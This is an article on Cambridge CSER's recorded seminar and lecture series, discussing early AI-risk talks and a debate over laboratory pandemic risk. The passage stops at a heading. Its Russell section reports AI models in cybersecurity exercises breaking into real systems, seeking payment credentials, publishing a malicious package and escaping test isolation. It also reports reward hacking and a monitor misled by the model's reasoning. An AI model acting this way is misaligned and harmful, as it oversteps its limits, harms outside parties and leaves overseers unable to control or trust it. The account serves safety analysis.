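# The Recorded Seminars and Public Lectures of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

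## What the series is and how it developed

Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study how humanity might die out or suffer a worldwide catastrophe. The centre began a monthly seminar in January 2015 and within a few weeks decided to film the talks and put them online. By the summer of 2016 the seminar had become a programme of public lectures on subjects as varied as AI, engineered viruses, population ethics and big data. Lectures of this kind continued until at least September 2025.

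Three people founded CSER in 2012: Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Their aim, which CSER's *About us* still quotes, was "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing humanity's long-term future. The first host was the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). CRASSH's description of its video collection, *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as CSER's manager and mentions a management committee and an international advisory board. CSER had almost no researchers of its own until its first postdocs arrived in September 2015, eight months after the seminars began, so the early series had to rely on guests. Since 2023 CSER has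 belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae now directs it.

CRASSH describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly defined it as a threat "that might wipe out humanity". The term usually also covers cases in which people survive but humanity permanently and drastically loses its prospects, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if something in the aftermath permanently prevented recovery.

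CSER has come to describe its subject more broadly. In late 2018 it wrote of risks that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction", and on its current home page it describes its field as "existential and global catastrophic risks". The broader wording suits the lectures better, since many of them dealt with dangers that few people expect to cause human extinction.

### The first seminars and the decision to record

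The centre had already held one large public event, on 26 February 2014, when its three founders spoke in Lady Mitchell Hall on "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", together with the Cambridge groups of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The invitation, CSER's *Public Lecture* (2014), advertised free entry without registration and drinks afterwards. CSER's *Surviving the 21st Century* later described the evening as the centre's inaugural public lecture, and a video of it is in the CRASSH collection. Public lectures and filming therefore both began before the seminars, which put CSER's events on a regular schedule in 2015.

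Nicholas Robinson, who administered the new series, announced it on a mailing list for philosophy events in Cambridge. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch would speak on Friday 16 January 2015, from 16:00 to 17:30, about experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. Derek Smith, Cambridge's professor of infectious disease informatics, would respond. The event, in Room SG1 of the Alison Richard Building, was free and open to anyone who booked online, and a drinks reception followed.

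This became the usual pattern, except that a named respondent was an occasional extra. Toby Ord's seminar in April also ended with drinks.

After the first seminar, CSER announced in *Gain of Function Influenza Research* (12 February 2015) that Lipsitch's video was online and that, "in response to the interest we've received", it would aim to record all its seminars. Each video would appear the week after the talk, on the event's page and on YouTube. Eight days later, with the recording plan already announced, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, gave the second seminar to an overflowing room. CSER apologised to people who could not get a seat, admitted that the level of interest had surprised it, and pointed them to its "brand new Youtube channel".

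Videos often took longer than the target of a week to go online. The university's media server gives a creation date for each video, and the event date is also known for twenty talks between January 2015 and November 2017. Eight of these twenty videos went up within seven days. Shanahan's took ten days, Lipsitch's seventeen and Ord's more than seven weeks.

### Seminars, lectures, internal talks and conference sessions

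Four sorts of event appear in CSER's records, and their names overlap enough to mislead anyone searching for a particular talk.

In Robinson's announcement, a CSER seminar was a monthly talk in a university room, open to anyone who booked. CSER's public lectures were just as open, but they tended to be in larger halls, with speakers who were often better known outside their fields.

The internal talks were by invitation only. Guests included the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the biologist John Sulston, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's progress report for CSER, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (August 2016). None of these guests' talks is on CSER's video page. By early 2020 the centre also had a weekly "Work-in-Progress" series (CSER, 2020).

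CSER has also held the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk every two years since December 2016. It is an ordinary academic conference, with sessions, question periods and a fee. The standard price for September 2026 was £120 and the student price was £60, according to the registration page, University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*. The sessions are easily confused with the lectures because CSER filmed many of them and published them as separate videos, each with a speaker's name and a title, like the lecture videos. Haydn Belfield of CSER posted a batch of the session videos in April 2019 under the heading "Lecture Videos", according to the listing in EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

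The distinction between seminars and public lectures blurred almost at once. Ord's talk of 24 April 2015 was announced as CSER's "next seminar". Three weeks later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell came from Berkeley to give what the centre billed as a "public lecture". CSER's *Russell and Ord lectures online* then announced the videos of both as "our two recent public talks". The philosopher Jane Heal gave another "public lecture" in November 2015. In February 2016, a talk by Charles Kennel on measuring the state of the planet entered the CRASSH collection under the label "CSER Seminar Series", but CSER's own video page lists it as a "Public Lecture".

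The labels "seminar" and "public lecture" still overlap. In May 2025 Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, spoke on nuclear deterrence and great-power rivalry at an event whose title ends in "seminar". The university's events calendar lists it under public lectures, in Talks.cam's *Strategic Stability and Management of Catastrophic Risk in a Highly Competitive World*. Either label is therefore weak evidence of what kind of event took place, and it makes more sense to treat the open talks as one series whose practices changed than as two parallel series.

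### The Blavatnik lectures

The change shows in the university calendar, Talks.cam. Its *Existential Risk Seminar Series* list, with Robinson as contact, holds only three talks, while its *CSER Public Lectures* list has thirteen between May 2016 and February 2018. The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave the first of these lectures on 9 May 2016, and CSER's video page labels it a "Blavatnik Public Lecture". By that August Ó hÉigeartaigh was using the Blavatnik name for the whole series, and his plans for the autumn listed monthly public lectures and invitation-only internal talks but no open seminar. The seminar seems to have become the lecture series sometime in spring 2016, without any announcement that it had ended.

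The series moved to larger rooms when it changed its name. Ehrlich, the physicist Max Tegmark (in 2017) and the geographer Jared Diamond (in 2018) spoke in the Babbage Lecture Theatre in the centre of town. Many other speakers used the Winstanley Lecture Theatre at Trinity College. Most slots still ran for about ninety minutes, although Diamond's was an hour.

CSER roughly kept to its monthly plan in the autumn of 2016. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster that blocks the sun, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both spoke in September. Kevin Esvelt and Luke Alphey discussed engineering biology to fight disease in October, and later that month Colin Melvin, from an investment firm, asked who really controls public companies. The lawyer Neal Katyal spoke in November, and CSER's first conference took place in December. The lectures then became less regular, with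 four within twelve days in April and May 2017 and four more spread between July and November.

At the end of 2018 CSER told its management board that it would "continue to hold at least six public lectures each year", most of them tied to a workshop. It had held only two in the preceding six months, by Wade Huntley on North Korea's nuclear policy in September and by Eli Fenichel on measuring natural capital in October. The last lectures known to have carried the Blavatnik name took place in 2019. Zia Mian, a physicist who works on nuclear disarmament, gave "A Conceivable Horizon of Horror" on 30 October, and Grethe Helene Evjen spoke on 18 November about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, Norway's Arctic store of the world's crop seeds.

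### What ran after 2020

The pandemic moved the talks online. Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, gave CSER a remote seminar on the institute's work on 21 September 2020, according to the institute's *Speaking Engagements*. In the summer of 2021 the centre turned to panels made up largely of its own staff. The first, on 1 July, was about doubt and uncertainty in the study of existential risk, and CSER's *Doom and Doubt* includes a video of it. Another, on 25 August, was about who creates such risks, judging by the title of CSER's *Who is Creating Existential Risk?* (2021). An online public lecture followed in January 2022.

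By then CSER was using "public lecture" for many kinds of event. Its events archive for November 2022 applies the label to a fireside chat with its researcher SJ Beard and to the London hub of an international forum on disaster risk. Events were also no longer all free or open to everyone. A September 2023 panel on a book by CSER researchers cost £15 and admitted only alumni and their guests, according to the University of Cambridge's notice, *The era of global risk*.

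Larger single events returned in 2024. Harari came back on 27 February for an evening CSER held with King's College, and argued that avoiding a global war is a condition for dealing with every other existential risk. CSER's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024) links to a recording of the event and announces that Harari was joining the centre as a research fellow. In April the artist and writer Georgina Voss talked about how people experience complex technological systems. CSER's *Experiencing Complex Systems* (2024) lists her slot as ninety minutes, the same as Lipsitch's nine years before. Ford's event in May 2025 was also ninety minutes and brought back the role of respondent, now shared by two panellists, Amadae and the disarmament specialist Paul Ingram.

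On 18 September 2025 the historian of science Lorraine Daston lectured at Corpus Christi College on how insurers deal with disasters for which they have no usable statistics. According to the abstract, in CSER's *Calculating without Statistics*, a natural disaster in a rich and well-insured region threatens the survival of insurance companies every fifty years or so. About twenty insurers went bankrupt after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, and Hurricane Betsy, in 1965, was the first Atlantic storm to cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Such shocks forced executives to ask what an insurable risk is, and Daston's abstract adds that climate change has reopened the question for reinsurers, the firms that insure other insurers. The topic is close to CSER's own problem, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate the risk. The terms of the event had hardly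 changed since 2015. Entry was free, and CSER promised to put a recording on YouTube shortly afterwards.

The public record does not show a regular open seminar still running. The university's seminar list had no upcoming talks in April 2026, and the announcements from 2020 onwards are for single events. CSER's page on the ticketing site Eventbrite listed 25 past events in August 2025, whereas a monthly series running since January 2015 would have passed 120. The Eventbrite count is incomplete, since CRASSH handled the bookings for the first seminar, but missing entries are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The weekly work-in-progress meetings may well continue, but no public source shows whether they do.

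CSER now does its regular teaching through a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The degree launched in 2025 with about thirty students, and CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in 2027 (Feder, 2026, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*).

### Where the recordings are

No single archive holds the whole series. The CRASSH collection on the university's media server has 23 items. It begins with the founders' lecture of February 2014 and includes nearly all the best-known early talks, among them those by Lipsitch, Shanahan, Ord, Russell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Its dated items stop in December 2017, and it is useful mainly for the first three years. The university's communications office keeps a second collection of 29 items under the same name, *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (University of Cambridge,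 2015). It mixes the CSER talks with sessions from the December 2016 conference, and only the small print under each video shows which are which.

In November 2025, CSER's own video page covered a longer period but had far fewer recordings from the early years. The oldest of its 29 entries was Lipsitch's seminar. The page also included Kennel, Ehrlich, Roff and Evjen, and a Blavatnik lecture by the philosopher Hilary Greaves on extinction risk and population ethics. Most of the other entries were conference sessions, panels and evidence to Parliament. Shanahan, Ord, Russell, Boden, Mian, Harari and Daston were missing.

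A talk may have been filmed even if its recording is missing from that page. The Shanahan, Ord, Russell and Boden videos are on the university's server, and CSER linked to Harari's recording in a news report. The YouTube channel was meant to bring all the recordings together, but in 2015 CSER put the Russell and Ord videos online elsewhere first and said only that they would reach the channel "shortly". It used the same word about Daston's lecture ten years later. Recordings of talks after 2017 are most likely to be on the channel or linked from individual news items. A photograph in CSER's report confirms that Mian's lecture took place, but neither the report nor the video page provides a recording.

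## Talks on artificial intelligence

Three of the open talks in the first half of 2015 were about human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the general cognitive abilities of a person. Murray Shanahan asked what kind of mind such an AI should have, and Stuart Russell asked how to give it the right aims. Margaret Boden doubted that anyone would build it in the foreseeable future. They spoke more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so later events are a fairly hard test of their arguments.

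### Shanahan: should the machine be like us?

The abstract of Shanahan's February seminar, *Minds Like Ours* (2015), began with a common warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human characteristics to things that are not human. An AI designed from first principles will reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it can modify and improve its own design. But engineers could instead try to make an AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain. The abstract implied that such an AI would be easier to predict, since people have long practice in predicting one another. It would also raise a moral problem, because a machine capable of empathy might also be capable of suffering, and Shanahan asked whether anyone really wants to create that.

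The weak point is the inference that a human-like AI would be safe. People can live with one another partly because they have similar bodies and roughly similar powers, and because laws can be enforced against them. A brain-like program that ran a thousand times faster than a brain, or in a million copies, would have none of those limits. Many people with ordinary brains have also done terrible things once they had enough power.

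Developers build today's language models by training a network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of human writing, and then adjusting it with further training. Nobody worked out the models' abilities from first principles or copied them from the brain.

Shanahan's later papers help to put the result in context. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that a chatbot plays a part, or more exactly keeps many possible characters in play at once. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) called the behaviour "very human-like on the surface" and what goes on underneath "radically exotic". He regarded a chatbot's professed desire to survive as role play, because chatbots of that time had no body, personal history or autobiographical memory that could make up a self worth preserving. In *Palatable Conceptions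 of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) judged such systems human-like in their command of language but otherwise stranger than a bee or an octopus, which at least share embodiment and a biological heritage with people.

Language models therefore behave a good deal like humans but have very little of a human-like mechanism, whereas the 2015 abstract kept the two together. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that human likeness would make these systems predictable, because people take familiar behaviour as evidence of a familiar mechanism.

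Calling it role play is not very reassuring either because, as Shanahan points out in his 2024 paper, when an agent can use tools, "real emails are sent", whatever part it is playing. His 2025 verdict covers only chatbots like those of early 2024, without tools, extended reasoning or memory between conversations. Many agents in 2026 have all three.

Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan now approaches suffering by asking how people would come to talk about and treat an exotic creature after getting to know it. He sets aside the idea that its suffering is a hidden fact nobody could ever check. His example is the octopus. A review found that octopuses met seven of eight criteria for sentience, based on their behaviour and nervous systems, and in 2022 the UK Parliament recognised them in law as sentient. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its training text is full of human descriptions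 of pain, so it would produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything.

### Russell: competence with the wrong objective

The announcement of Russell's May lecture, CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), included his claim that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". Krakovna's short notice, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015), names containment and value alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) among the problems he discussed. Russell's slides for a talk of the same title, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, set out the steps of his argument most clearly, though they may not be the ones he showed in Cambridge. A listener's write-up of the Cambridge lecture agrees with the slides on the main points.

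AI researchers are trying to build ever more intelligent systems, and Russell thinks they may well succeed. A highly capable system will be very good at achieving its objective, but people are bad at writing down everything they care about, like King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. If an objective omits something that people value, the best way of achieving it will often push that thing to an extreme. Almost any objective also becomes easier to achieve for a system that keeps itself running, protects its goal from change and acquires money and computing power. Even an instruction to calculate pi could therefore put a sufficiently capable machine in conflict with people. The argument doesn't assume malice and requires, in the words of the slides, "only competent decision making".

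In his slides, Russell considers containing the machine by sealing it off from its environment or by letting it only answer questions. He raises doubts about both, since a completely sealed system is useless and a superintelligent question-answerer may need an agent inside it to direct its computations. According to the listener, Russell's hunch in Cambridge was that constraining a superintelligence would not work, so researchers should concentrate on its motives. He added that civil engineering has no separate profession for making sure bridges stay up, and that AI research should not have one for safety either.

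His main proposal for getting the motives right was inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify the reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it.

Suppose a household robot sees a woman walk to work. The road takes ten minutes and the path through the park takes fifteen. The robot considers two hypotheses, that she cares only about speed or that she enjoys the park, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Because people are not perfectly consistent, it assumes she would take the park path one day in eight if she cares only about speed, and three days in four if she enjoys the park. She takes the park path, which is six times as probable if she enjoys the park (3/4 divided by 1/8), so the odds that she enjoys it become 6 to 1, or about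 86%. After three such mornings, the odds are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1, or about 99.5%.

The robot should not conclude that it ought to stroll in the park itself. Russell's slides also describe a cooperative version of the method, in which the robot tries to maximise the human's payoff without being sure what that payoff is. This uncertainty is meant to make the robot careful, since an irreversible step might destroy something the human values that the robot has not yet learned about.

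But the woman might also have walked in the park three times because she wrongly believed it was quicker, or because she was avoiding a neighbour on the road. An observer can infer what people want from their behaviour only by first assuming something about their beliefs and mistakes. This is probably the most serious objection to the method, and Russell concedes much of it in his slides: people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", and their values differ. He replies that there is a vast amount of evidence about how people behave and how they feel about one another's behaviour.

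Current training methods follow Russell's proposal only in part. Language models first learn to predict human text, which is closer to imitation than to working out anyone's goals. The next step is more like the proposal. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The second model is in effect a reward inferred from human choices, although a rater's choice between two paragraphs reveals much less about human goals than a person's life does.

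But developers also train models on tasks with a fixed, automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This is the old arrangement Russell criticised, in which the objective is specified in advance and the system has no built-in doubt about whether it is the right one. Its typical failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

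#### A test of the claim about malice

Anthropic's report on four intrusions by its models, published in September 2026, is good evidence on whether competence without malice is dangerous. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to find a secret on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems.

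In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to do so and a phone number to register one, so it tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The incident is a small, clear example of Russell's point about acquiring resources. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

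Russell was right that serious harm needs no malice, but his account leaves out how badly the models reasoned. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to judge that they came from real systems. When researchers edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its errors tended to favour continuing the task, which is different from knowingly pursuing a bad objective.

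The episode also weakens the hope that human-like machines will be easier to understand. In July, Anthropic said the models had carried out the attacks because they believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs. Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled one type of automated monitor.

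Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, reject this framing. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), they argue that the hacking cases were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of runaway models shifts blame from a company to its product. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But poor isolation explains only how the models reached real systems, not why one of them kept attacking as evidence mounted that its targets were real. Anthropic was also judging its own products. It has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

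Russell's doubts that constraint can work on a superintelligence remain untested, but containment of current systems has already failed, both through human error and through the models' own efforts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, so constraints on current systems are imperfect but worth having.

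Russell's demand that safety be part of AI research has had more success. The main developers now do alignment work themselves, and some of it helps. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But no bridge engineer would accept 30%, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe. The "provably beneficial" AI that Russell asked for is still a long way off.

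### Boden: obstacles and present worries

Boden thought fears of a takeover were misplaced. In a 2018 interview with the British Academy, she gave two reasons: robots will not be intelligent enough, and they "don't want anything". Her CSER lecture in June 2015 was about the first reason. The second does little to weaken Russell's argument, which requires only a system that is too good at what it is designed to do.

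In the abstract of *Human-level AI*, Boden (2015) held that AGI "isn't on the horizon" and might never arrive, and that there will therefore be no Singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. She named three obstacles: relevance, the lack of a semantic web, and computer vision.

She called relevance a conceptual version of the frame problem, which originally arose in programs that use logic to reason about actions. If a robot moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the cup's position changes, but its colour and the price of milk do not. The program needs a way to infer what stays the same without a separate rule for every unaffected fact. The broader problem is how a mind with millions of beliefs picks out the few that matter now without first checking all the others, which people do constantly but can hardly explain.

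According to a listener's account, her example in Cambridge was a young man who can pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman who can pick 20. Asked how much they would pick together, an AI would answer 50, while an adult would recognise the innuendo and suggest rather less. Some of the audience correctly doubted that machines would go on failing at such questions. Chatbots now handle this kind of innuendo routinely.

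Long, complicated work is a harder test, because a system must keep deciding what to attend to. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured performance on such work for METR by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes human testers. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

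The results in mathematics are even more striking. Over the summer of 2026, AI companies announced a series of mathematical breakthroughs. Gebru and Bender thought the results were less novel than they looked, but whether a result is novel is a separate question from whether a machine can work through a hard problem.

Boden's point still partly holds, because AI seems to have solved the problem of relevance only in part, and best where mistakes are easy to detect. A proof either passes the checker or fails, so a system can try many irrelevant ideas and easily discard them. Where nothing checks the answer, judgement about what matters is more important, and the models are weaker. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it"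 within a year. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI's models manage on the company's own work at 80% reliability, and 41 times for Google's.

The semantic web was a plan to label the content of web pages so that programs could reason about its meaning. Boden was right that this had not been achieved on the scale its advocates had hoped, but she was wrong that general AI needed it. Language models picked up a great deal of human knowledge from ordinary unlabelled text.

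Several people in her audience were already disputing her account of computer vision in 2015. Shanahan's 2024 paper records that the leading chatbots could by then discuss images that users uploaded. Seeing well enough to work in a stranger's kitchen is harder, but vision no longer looks like a reason to think human-level AI is very far off. The three obstacles have proved weak grounds for her forecast. The listener understood her to mean that anyone expecting AGI within a century would be disappointed. A decade later, that prediction looks very unlikely to come true.

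Boden's worries about the present have held up better. Unemployment is the least clear case. Naam describes a gap between test scores and real work inside the AI companies, which is a reason to expect AI to replace whole jobs more slowly than the scores suggest. According to Silicon Republic's *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, Boden also worried that young professionals who rely on AI might lack the training to deal with intractable problems.

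Computer companions were a rather far-sighted choice for 2015. According to Silicon Republic, Boden particularly feared the use of computers where two people ought to have a relationship, as in the care of children and the elderly. Her reason is plain from the abstract of a later Cambridge lecture for a different research centre, *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden* (Boden, 2018), which held that "computers can't care". Governments now treat the danger as a practical one. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk organisation that published Krakovna's notice of the Russell lecture. Their plans included a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, aimed at dangerous companion apps.

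According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling in September 2026 for states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Boden thought the Singularity was an illusion, but said that worrying about it had alerted AI researchers to the real dangers.

### Later talks

In January 2016 Kay Firth-Butterfield described the Ethics Advisory Panel that she led at Lucid, an AI company. According to the notice in CRASSH's collection, the talk would cover the panel's composition, its mandate and the company's reasons for having it. With any such panel, it is unclear whether the company will follow advice that would cost it money. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger in one respect, because the investigators come from outside the company and employees may share confidential information with them.

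In May 2017 Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, explained how deep learning grew out of earlier research on them. Deep learning underlies modern computer vision and language models, and therefore much of what Boden's forecast got wrong. That autumn Max Tegmark presented his book *Life 3.0*. In his blurb, he complained that people talked a lot about jobs and weapons but that very few scientists talked seriously about what more advanced AI would eventually bring, whereas Boden had wanted attention to shift from advanced AI to nearer-term concerns.

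In a later recorded talk, listed on CSER's video page, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued that competition law is among the most important levers for governing AI. Authorities can already use it against very large companies, without waiting for a new AI statute. But it can also hinder coordination between AI developers, since agreements between rivals to hold back are legally suspect. Anthropic now supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", and a government that wanted such coordination would have to make room for it in the law.

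Yuval Noah Harari returned to AI in a February 2024 lecture recorded by CSER. He said the letters should stand for "alien intelligence", because "artificial" suggests something under human control. He compared the AI of that year to an amoeba and said it might take only a couple of decades to reach the stage of Tyrannosaurus rex. Harari also warned that within a few years AI could escape human control and enslave or annihilate humanity.

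The amoeba comparison illustrates the speed of progress but gives no reason to expect any particular rate. METR's measurements are meant to provide such a reason. The word "alien" describes only part of what Shanahan had found in language models, because it leaves out their human-like command of language. In the discussion, Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, took up Harari's main theme of global war and suggested that a war would probably speed up the development of military AI.

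## Talks on pandemics, extinction odds and rare disasters

Other speakers discussed disasters that have never happened, so nobody can estimate their risk by counting past cases. Marc Lipsitch, who opened the series in January 2015, asked how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic, and in April Toby Ord asked how likely humanity is to die out. The answers to both questions depend partly on what people can learn from a long period without such a disaster.

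### The odds of a laboratory pandemic

Lipsitch spoke about gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Some virologists had modified influenza viruses that are dangerous to people, and to which people have little immunity, so that they spread easily among mammals. In the abstract of *Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments in potentially pandemic pathogens*, Lipsitch (2015) argued that supporters overstate the benefits of such studies and that other approaches are scientifically better and safer. Derek Smith responded, but the published description omits his reply.

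Supporters hoped the experiments would show which animal viruses were close to causing a pandemic, so that governments could prepare vaccines in time. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) had disputed this a month before the seminar in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They pointed out that nobody had identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began. A genetic change that makes one strain more dangerous may have no effect on another, so a list of warning signs can mislead.

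They also thought that people were counting the benefits wrongly, because money spent on these experiments is not available for other influenza research, vaccine development and surveillance. The fair comparison is therefore between two programmes of equal cost, one with the risky experiments and one without. The possibility of unforeseen benefits does not strengthen the case for the experiments, since safer research may have such benefits too. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, under which an experiment that endangers lives must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method can achieve. Even a low-risk experiment fails this test if a safer method can achieve the same benefits.

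To estimate the risk, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection, the chance that it spreads worldwide, and the number of deaths if it does. There is no record of pandemics from this research, but American records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Estimates of the chance that one infected worker sets off global spread ran from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the first two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or roughly 1% to 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years.

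Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If the new virus spread as widely among the roughly 7 billion people alive when the article was published, and killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, it would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. The article originally gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its own inputs. Multiplying the corrected range by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. In nearly every year nobody would die, and the average is high only because a rare pandemic would kill so many people.

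#### The reply from Rotterdam

A week after the seminar, Ron Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures were far too high. Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, did this kind of research himself. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he started from a rate below 1 per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's special equipment and training, then reduced the result further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. That left less than one infection per 10 million worker-years.

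He reduced the chance of spread in the same way. He divided the 5% to 60% range by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because a virus adapted to animals would probably spread less well among people. He concluded that an infection that spread further would occur far less than once in 33 billion years at a facility with ten workers, and called the risk "negligible". His estimate per worker is at least a hundred million times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby had derived from a second set of American data.

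In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected that nobody had measured the factors of ten and 100. They also rejected the inference from the absence of viral infections. If an accident has not happened in *n* years, its yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in *n* years. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this upper limit is about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace.

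Their other evidence came from three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each, infectious material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know that a dangerous virus had contaminated it. The equipment and vaccinations that protect staff in the high-containment laboratory do little for people in the laboratory that receives the material.

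If Fouchier is right about animal-adapted viruses, the experiments are less useful as well as less risky. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, for illustration, that only a quarter of the engineered strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, but health officials who used the experiments to identify threats would be chasing a relatively harmless virus three times out of four.

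In April, Fouchier (2015) answered another critic in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*. He agreed that his factor of ten needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He kept his conclusion and complained that critics were presenting apocalyptic scenarios as fact.

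His figure of 33 billion years is not believable, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his safeguards fail in a way he did not consider, and that the risk in that case is 0.05% per worker-year, the low end of his opponents' range. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 2 million per worker-year, more than 100,000 times his estimate.

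He had a stronger case against the highest death tolls. The 60% fatality rate comes from confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and doctors may never test people who are only mildly ill. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missed cases, but they did not consider the matter settled. The case for caution does not depend on the 60% figure, since a virus that killed 1% of those it infected would still kill millions.

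Fouchier also argued that nature is much more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic, since natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. This is true even on his opponents' figures, since the natural rate is about 3.3% a year and the rate for six laboratories together is 0.06% to 0.6%. But if pandemics from the two sources were equally deadly, the experiments would have to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by 2% to 18% to offset the risk they add. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence of a benefit that large.

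#### American policy

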